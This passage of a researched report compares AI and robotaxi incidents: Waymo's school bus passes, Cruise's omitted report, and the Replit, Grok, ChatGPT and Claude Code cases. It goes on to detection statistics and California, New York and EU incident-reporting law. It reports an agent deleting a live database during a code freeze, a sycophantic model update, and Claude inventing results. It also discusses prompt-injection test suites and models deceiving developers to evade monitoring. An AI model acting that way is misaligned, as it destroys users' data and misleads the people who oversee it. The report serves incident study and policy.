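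In the next violation, on 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News. By mid-January the total was 24. Five violations in eight weeks that included two school holidays is about one per week of term, so the rate had not fallen far from 1.5 a week.

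The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, describes one of these cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus facing it across a four-lane road. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

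The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car waited correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not established why. The assistant may have had a poor view or too little time, or may simply have made a mistake. As at Kenwood High School, adding a person did not help when that person was wrong and nothing checked the answer. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus, though this would make the wait slightly longer.

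Human drivers did no better that morning. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still.

The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370, a local radio station. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

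On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the agency counted all 19 of Austin's autumn violations, at least 20 more must have followed.

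This doesn't prove that the fix failed. The period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it, so most of the incidents could have come after it even if the weekly rate fell. Some may also have had different causes, like the wrong answer from Michigan. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query is meant to determine what caused the incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. It could lead to another recall. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, it has largely solved the problem, though schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

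### Whether Waymo should have stopped at school hours

The district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo's software drives thousands of cars for a total of about two million miles a week, far more than any person drives. But a software fault causes the same mistake in every car in the fleet, while a careless motorist endangers children on only one route. The fault also remains until the company changes the software, however many tickets it receives.

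Waymo told the district that it assessed the risk differently. Its best argument is that passengers who can't get a Waymo will mostly travel in human-driven cars, which crash more often. A pause to protect children near buses might therefore lead to more injuries elsewhere.

That would be a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet for months, but it is weaker against a pause of about eight hours on school days in one city, which would have moved relatively few trips to other cars. Waymo also had milder options, such as routing its cars away from bus stops during those hours. In October it already knew the cause and that its cars did not yet have the fix, so a short restriction would have been reasonable.

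### What Cruise left out in 2023

A regulator that relies on companies' reports needs some way to check them, as the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, showed in October 2023.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the event as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

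The report that Cruise filed with NHTSA the next day described the collision but left out the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging when staff met officials and played them video from the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves, but that a bad internet connection had interfered with playback.

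California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars. The fines came in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

The fines of about $2.1 million were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits mattered far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

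The reporting order made Cruise's omission punishable, but officials could find it only by watching the complete video, which came from Cruise's own car. In Austin, the decisive footage came from cameras that Waymo did not control, so the company could not have shortened it. NHTSA's demand for video from before and after each violation closes part of the gap, but a company can still leave out an event that nobody else recorded.

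### Crashes per mile

Asked about the buses, Waymo pointed to its overall record, telling CBS that its cars have a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). This comparison is possible because Waymo's total mileage is known and human drivers do the same job.

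Kusano and colleagues, writing in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human crashes in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. They took Waymo's crashes from its compulsory reports to NHTSA, its mileage from the company, and the human crashes from police records, allowing for injuries that people never report. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

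The authors work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but they published their method, and outsiders can check the crash reports. The allowance for unreported injuries is uncertain, though an error there would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference. An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, also partly by Waymo staff, used liability claims instead and found a similarly large advantage.

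The study has other limits that matter more here:

- Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers have roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about 0.7 over the distance studied.
- The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo could beat it comfortably and still be worse than a careful taxi driver at some tasks.
- The data end seven months before the release that caused the school bus fault, and an average over many versions says little about the newest one.
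- An illegal pass without a collision adds nothing to the crash rate.

The last limit means that the cars can be much safer overall and still have a dangerous fault in one situation, so Waymo can be right about its record even though the district was right to complain. A low crash rate is a good reason to keep the service running, but not to leave the fault unfixed.

### The missing rate for school buses

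For school buses, the relevant measure of use is how often a car meets a stopped bus, not how many miles it drives. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo said only that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that it was confident of doing better than human drivers.

Austin's figures allow a rough test of that confidence. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 195 a week over some 36 school weeks. Waymo's 1.5 a week was about 0.8 per cent of that total. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8 per cent of the traffic that met stopped buses in autumn 2025.

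Waymo's share of Austin traffic is unknown. Suppose it had 300 cars there among 500,000 private cars, and each drove five times as much as a private car. Waymo would then account for about 0.3 per cent of traffic, and its cars would have passed school buses illegally at more than twice the average rate. Other assumptions could reverse this result, because robotaxis and school buses each concentrate in certain districts.

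Waymo could replace these guesses with an actual count. In December 2025, NHTSA asked the company how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. But according to Bot Mutiny, the agency has marked even the total number of incidents confidential in its new filing.

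## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases make up eleven episodes, counting Grok's three changes and the two Claude Code campaigns separately. Times in the table run from the first known sign of trouble to the first steps that addressed it.

| Episode | Who noticed first | Time to intervention | Stage that failed | Missing control | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
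| GPT-4o update | Testers had doubts; users found the fault | 3 days to a prompt change, 4 to the rollback | Testing before release | A sycophancy test that could block a launch | OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy |
| Adam Raine | OpenAI's software, allegedly | No human intervention in about 4 months of flags | Escalation | Human review of repeated self-harm flags | Parental controls and alerts |
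| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's software and reviewers | Ban in the month of detection; no police referral in the next 8 months | Outside reporting | A more flexible threshold for referrals | New referral criteria |
| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently users of X | Hours | Testing before release | Review that one employee could not bypass | Public system prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear: xAI's staff or users | 16 hours | Testing before release, then monitoring | A check of the live prompt against the approved one | xAI removed the old instructions |
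| Grok's image edits | People outside xAI | About 3 weeks to the main restrictions | Testing before release | A block on sexualised edits of real people | Restrictions on edits; an EU ban |
| Replit | The customer | Too late: the agent had already deleted the data | Intervention | Separate databases and limited access | Both controls now exist |
| Claude Code, extortion | Anthropic | Not public | Monitoring | A classifier for this kind of attack | Anthropic began building one |
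| Claude Code, espionage | Anthropic | Start not public; bans over 10 days | Monitoring | Earlier detection of linked requests | Anthropic blocks some requests on arrival |
| Kenwood High School | School safety staff and a police representative | 2 minutes to cancel the alert, which did not stop the police | Escalation | A check of the alert's status before sending officers | Retraining and new alert procedures |
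| Waymo | Waymo's monitoring and somebody with a camera | 44 days to the first updated cars, 56 to the last | Testing before release, then intervention | Tests that revealed the fault; a pause at school hours | A software fix and recall, though violations continued |

The last column is probably incomplete, because organisations leave much of their response unpublished. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of published responses to AI incidents, lists engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring among the steps that usually stay in internal documents.

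### Warnings that nobody had to act on

In several cases, people or software detected the danger early. OpenAI's testers felt the April update was off, its classifiers allegedly flagged Raine's messages for months, and its reviewers read Van Rootselaar's conversations. Waymo's engineers knew in October why their cars were passing buses.

No rule seems to have specified what had to happen after any of these warnings. The testers could object to the release but not delay it, and nobody had to read the conversation, however many times it was flagged for self-harm. A useful rule would set a threshold and name someone who must respond by a deadline. For example, OpenAI could have required a reviewer to read a teenager's conversation within an hour of the fifth high-scoring flag in a week. The reviewer could still have decided to do nothing, but would have had to record why.

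Staff may also need a way to bypass a manager who disagrees with them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, where a proposal for a protected channel outside the normal hierarchy found support but not consensus. Such a channel might have helped at OpenAI in June 2025, if the whistleblowers are right that its leaders overruled the safety team, but it would not have helped Raine if nobody ever read the flags.

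Early warnings may be rarer in general than they are in these cases, because a warning leaves a record that makes a case easier to reconstruct. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 public incidents and classed 19 as silent, meaning that the failure was discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. This is weak evidence, because the set is small and one independent researcher assembled it.

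Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could have revealed from those that a known kind of monitor would have caught if it had been in place. The April update belongs to the second group, since tests for sycophancy already existed.

### Small changes with light review

Five episodes began with an update to a system people were already using: OpenAI's April release, the three changes to Grok, and Waymo's August software. OpenAI and xAI seem to have decided how closely to review each change by its size, although its reach mattered more. Waymo may be an exception, since even thorough tests can miss an interaction between two features.

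Updates also have the advantage that the company can often go back to the old version. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that faulty code caused 21.5 per cent of the incidents it examined at Microsoft, but only 7.6 per cent of the fixes changed any code, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker steps such as a rollback. OpenAI and xAI likewise reversed their faulty text updates within hours or days, while Waymo took weeks to send out new software.

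### Faults, misuse and product decisions

The April update, Grok's two prompt failures, the Replit deletion and Waymo's illegal passes were mainly faults, in which the system did something its maker did not want. The Claude Code campaigns were misuse. Grok's image edits combined misuse with a product decision.

These kinds of incident need different remedies. Better testing can find a fault, but it would not have identified which of Anthropic's customers were spies. When the problem is a product decision, the feature may pass every test of whether it works, so someone with the power to stop it has to ask before launch what people will do with it.

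Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about. AI failures contributed to 89, far more than any other mechanism did. In 48 others, outsiders couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because they didn't know which model was involved. The sample supports the emphasis on faults, but it can't show how much of the deliberate harm a mainstream developer could have prevented.

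Negligence is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, and notes that some involve reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. A low count of intentional harm by developers may therefore partly reflect how little outsiders know about developers' decisions.

### Reversible harm and the number of people affected

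The cases differ in whether the harm can be undone. Lemkin got his data back, but nothing can undo the deaths in the ChatGPT cases or the handcuffing of Taki Allen at gunpoint, and the women whose pictures Grok altered cannot recall the copies.

Quick detection and rollback are a reasonable way to manage reversible harm but a poor way to manage harm that is irreversible from the first event. Waymo was fortunate that its cars passed many buses without hitting a child, which gave the company time to find the fault. Industries with a longer history of dangerous accidents systematically collect reports of near misses for this reason, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

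The number of people affected also changes what monitoring can find. A fault in ChatGPT's default model soon produces complaints, whereas one teenager's conversations barely affect an average. Harm may also be spread so thinly that nobody recognises it as an incident. Hoffmann describes a gunfire detection system in Chicago that sent police out about 70 times a day. An evaluation found that officers then reached emergency calls more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest, effects that no single false alarm would have revealed.

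### Who finds the failures

People outside the company identified the problem first in at least four episodes: the April update, Grok's replies in May, its image edits and the Replit deletion. Anthropic found both Claude Code campaigns, OpenAI's systems detected Van Rootselaar's account, and safety staff in Baltimore County spotted the false alert.

No single organisation is in a good position to find every failure. In Austin, Waymo had data from its cars and the school district had cameras on its buses. The Future Society says that confidentiality clauses often prevent the companies that build a model and those that use it from seeing each other's data, so neither can trace where a failure began.

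Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined a much larger sample of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database. They used software to look for evidence that organisations had met requirements in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5 per cent) through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. In 77.1 per cent of incidents, the study found no evidence of post-market monitoring, the continuing checks that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems after release.

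Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5 per cent counted as compliant or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3 per cent of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues say monitoring plausibly contributes to better compliance, but they warn that well-run organisations may simply be better at both monitoring and compliance.

Several weaknesses make the comparison much less impressive than it looks:

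- The 87.5 per cent is 21 incidents out of 24, so a few coding errors would change it noticeably.
- The software looked for keywords, mostly in news reports, which may never mention a company's monitoring. Anyone who coded the Waymo case from early coverage of the Atlanta video could have missed the company's own detection work, which it described in its December recall filing.
- News reports also contain mistakes. For Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a check against more detailed sources led to corrections in 76 of 253 incident records. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.
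- The monitoring score partly depended on how somebody had detected the incident. If a company's own monitoring found it, that was already evidence of monitoring, so the result is partly circular. A school that based grades partly on attendance would also find that pupils who attended got better grades.

On the US framework, which also counts steps such as recalls and public disclosure, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8 per cent against 58.1 per cent. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, but monitoring counts towards this score too.

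The finding that companies detected only 5 per cent is more useful if read as a figure about failures that became public, since a company has little reason to publicise a fault it caught early. Mumtaz and colleagues also excluded malicious misuse, so neither Claude Code campaign would have qualified.

Microsoft's internal records show a very different pattern. People reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in its AI services, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, and automated monitors detected the other 61.7 per cent. Some of the people reporting were Microsoft's own engineers. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent of incidents. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors for these services were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

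The two results could describe the same company. Suppose it has 1,000 incidents, of which its monitors detect 617 and people report the other 383. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the detected incidents and 30 per cent of the reported ones become public. The public record will then contain about six incidents that the monitors detected and 115 that they missed. The company will appear to detect 5 per cent of its failures when it detects 62 per cent. However, Microsoft's incidents were mostly technical faults, so its monitors may not be as good at detecting harms such as flattery.

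Companies seldom announce incidents to investors either. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to filings that companies must make under US securities law. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent, in those filings. This figure measures disclosure rather than detection, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. This is probably because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and harm spread across the public may cost the company nothing.

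### Failures without an attacker

The Replit case involved no attacker, although security researchers often study agents by attacking them. The Agent Incident Registry, compiled by Kumar and colleagues, suggests that such failures are common. Of its 487 records, 92 describe failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. Another 285 describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm.

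That contrast doesn't mean that accidents are more dangerous than attacks, because an accident usually becomes public after it has hurt somebody, while researchers try to publish attacks before anyone gets hurt. The contrast does reveal a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker's instructions trigger all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents. An agent could therefore pass every case and still delete its user's database by accident.

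Wang and colleagues built a separate collection and found a similar pattern. Of 72 agent incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data. Their count of incidents without an attacker, which also includes some from developers' tests, rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents became more common and got more press coverage over that time, so the rise is not evidence that individual agents became less reliable.

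They also tested whether the causes given in news reports were plausible. For each incident, their software built an offline copy and a control that lacked only the blamed cause. In the Replit version, an agent had to fix a bug during a code freeze. Running the app's tests wiped the live database in the copy, while the control's tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions with the copy and in none of the 15 control sessions.

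This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most entries in the table's missing-controls column. It supports the view that separate databases would have prevented the deletion at Replit in July 2025, and it suggests that better models alone had not removed the danger by late 2026. It cannot prove what happened at Replit, because the models are newer and the researchers did not have the company's logs.

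Across all 108 reconstructions, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. In a further experiment, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut the harm for every model, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the harm at 83 to 98 per cent.

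### Autonomy and harm

Kumar and colleagues also recorded how independently each system had acted. They concentrated on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records for assistants and 54 per cent of those for fully autonomous systems. The researchers say their data cannot show that autonomy causes harm.

Their main reason is that the records for each level come from different sources. The table below groups their counts by source. "Actual use" covers attacks outside the lab and failures without an attacker, while "research" covers weaknesses that somebody reported or demonstrated.

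| Type of system | Harmful records, all sources | Harmful records from actual use | Harmful records from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, records from actual use usually involve harm, and records from research almost never do. Assistants have a low overall share of records involving harm mainly because 76 of their 83 records come from research. More than half of the records for fully autonomous systems come from actual use.

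Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares across the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of sources. The results were 42 per cent for assistants, 41 for copilots, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones, so the steady rise disappeared. These adjusted figures are fragile too, because some of the groups used to calculate them contain only one or two records.

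Even with a better mix of sources, calculating a rate of harm would require knowing how much each type of system was used. There are 7 records of harm for assistants and 32 for fully autonomous systems. If assistants had completed 1,000 times as many tasks as autonomous systems, an autonomous task would have been about 4,600 times as likely to end in recorded harm. If autonomous systems had instead completed ten times as many tasks as assistants, an autonomous task would have been less than half as likely to end in recorded harm as an assistant's task.

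There are other reasons to treat the registry with caution. One research website supplied many of the 336 records, and excluding them raises the share with real harm from 24 to 31 per cent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see the risk, but they argue against the most alarming reading of their own numbers.

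None of this shows that autonomy is harmless. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with different amounts of freedom. Wang and colleagues came close by requiring a user's confirmation in some of their reconstructions, and the five models caused no harm in those cases. But the user was simulated. It approved only what the task called for and, unlike a person, did not get tired of reading requests.

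## Which incidents the law requires companies to report

The incident collections described so far contain only what somebody chose to publish. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. Most of the 2025 cases happened before these laws applied, and few would clearly have required a report even if the laws had been in force.

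| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
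| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025 for new models |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers seldom publish how many calculations a model's training took, so outsiders often cannot tell which models the law covers.

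The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody obtains, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or injury.
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

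A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

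If a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A company with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

New York copied California's definition but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer cannot delay reporting by keeping its investigation open. Governor Kathy Hochul had wanted 15 days and reports only of confirmed incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislators got both changed. Repeat violations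 can cost up to $3 million.

Two other state laws deal with oversight more than with single incidents. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If the law covers ChatGPT, those responses might count towards such a total, but the total would not show that they all went to one boy. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could examine how a company handles warnings before anyone gets hurt.

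### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

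One death is therefore enough to require a report, but the main reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, exam marking and border control, and systems that serve as safety components of certain products. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report once it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

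*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments.

Lawyers and policy trackers differ on how the delay affects incident reporting. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act and leaves other dates unchanged. The reporting duty is in Chapter IX, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which companies would have to report, so the duty is probably delayed in practice despite its formal date.

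Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show they comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

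### The cases under these laws

The table treats each case as if it had happened where the law applies and after it took effect. It also assumes that the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were large enough for the law to cover. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court or regulator could disagree with them.

| Case | California and New York | EU duty for general-purpose models |
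|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No | Probably not, unless it seriously harmed somebody's health |
| Adam Raine | Probably not, though "loss of control" is open to argument | Arguably yes |
| Tumbler Ridge | Probably not | Arguable, but the link to the model is weaker |
| Grok's posts, May and July 2025 | No | Only if they broke laws that protect fundamental rights |
| Grok's image edits | No | Probably yes, because of the harm to the people shown |
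| Replit | No: nobody was hurt and the loss was small | Probably not, since Lemkin recovered his data |
| Claude Code, extortion | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Claude Code, espionage | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Kenwood High School | No: a gun detector is not a frontier model | No |
| Waymo | No: nobody was hurt | No |

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems would probably not cover any more of these incidents. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not include ordinary chatbots, coding tools or gun detection in schools, and the Act leaves most questions about self-driving cars to separate vehicle laws. American companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but that rule did not apply to the Waymo cars that passed school buses, because they did not crash.

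Companies will find it difficult to judge borderline cases. Before the AI Act took effect, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified as a key issue that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to assess consistently.

### The espionage campaign under California's law

The spies who used Claude Code broke into government agencies and companies. This doesn't meet SB 53's definition of an incident that companies must report, though it sounds like the sort of event the law should cover.

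The first kind of incident involves access to a model's weights, which the spies never had. They used Claude as customers. The third requires death or injury, and Anthropic reported neither. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer. Here the users deceived Claude, and although Claude misled the spies by inventing results, it did not deliberately evade Anthropic's monitoring.

The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk, where the campaign seems to fail two tests. One requires that the attack proceed without meaningful human oversight, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A lawyer could argue that a few minutes of review after hours of automated work is not meaningful oversight, which would make the dispute about Claude's autonomy a legal question.

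The second test is size, and nothing public suggests losses above $1 billion. Stolen secrets are hard to price, but if each victim counts as a separate incident, the losses from each would be even further below that threshold. Anthropic would therefore probably have had no duty to tell California, although it informed the authorities anyway.

The EU's code fits the case much better. Signatories have five days from learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, to make a first report. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, so its first report could have been due halfway through.

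### Adam Raine's death under EU law

ChatGPT is not a high-risk system under the Act, so OpenAI would not have had to report to a national authority. The reporting duty for general-purpose models is more likely to apply, because its definition of an incident includes a death to which a model led "indirectly". The family says that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and discouraged him from seeking help elsewhere. If that is right, ChatGPT could plausibly have led to his death indirectly.

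OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, but under the code a company must report if it suspects a reasonable likelihood of a link, even if no court has ruled on it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm doubts this will hold in practice.

Under the code, a company has ten days to report a death after learning of it. If OpenAI first learned of Raine's death when his parents sued on 26 August 2025, its report would have been due by 5 September, nearly five months after he died. The hundreds of flags before his death would not have required a report, because no serious incident had happened yet.

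California's SB 53 would probably not require a company to report a single suicide. The law does not define "loss of control", but the phrase more naturally describes a model that acts against its developer's attempts to stop it. The family's lawyers could still argue that a model is out of its developer's control if its safeguards fail in long conversations.

The state's 24-hour rule would not have covered the warnings about Van Rootselaar, because it applies only when an event already counts as a critical safety incident, and a user's violent messages do not. SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. OpenAI staff who wanted to warn the police about one user would probably have had to rely on California's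 older whistleblower law.

### Why legislators set high thresholds

The California Legislature wrote its law to learn about serious risks from the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Engineers and lawyers have to work on each report, often while they are still trying to fix the problem. Reports may also contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers, so California and New York exempt them from their public records laws.

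A low threshold could also overwhelm the authorities with reports. If OpenAI had to report each of the estimated 1.2 million people a week whose conversations suggest suicidal intent, and an official spent five minutes on each report, the work would take about 2,500 full-time staff, who would probably miss the worst cases.

These are good reasons not to require a report of every error, but they do not justify waiting for 50 casualties. An authority that learns only about disasters cannot help prevent the first one. The state laws would not have required a report of Waymo's illegal passes, which revealed a dangerous fault before it injured a child, or of the April update. California's definition does include one kind of near miss, a model that deceives its developer without yet causing harm, so legislators evidently accept that some near misses should be reported.

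### Aviation's confidential reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Wei and Heim found that few systems are designed both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them. People are less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it, so one solution is to run a separate system for each purpose.

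The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates violations and can punish them, but it also has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. In the best-known confidential system, a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can send an account to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lesson. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

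Several reporting channels together can produce a fairly complete record. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and some add details missing from the first report.

An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could have taken reports from the testers who felt that the April update was off, or from a Waymo engineer who saw a car drive past a school bus. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A detailed account of a fault in a leading chatbot could identify the company and perhaps the employee. People who share their employer's information would also need legal protection.

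The law could require companies to report a few near misses that are easy to define. Safety rollbacks would be a good start. A company that withdraws a model, prompt or feature because of dangerous behaviour has already decided that something went wrong, so it wouldn't need to make a difficult legal judgement. This rule would have covered the April update and both of Grok's text failures, and would produce far fewer reports than a rule about individual conversations. The rule might make some companies slower to roll back a faulty update, so the report should be short and carry no automatic penalty.

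### What a report about an agent should contain

California's reporting form only has to cover the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. An official could learn from such a report that an agent deleted a database but not why it did so.

Companies must report much more under the EU's code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents of a report as a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

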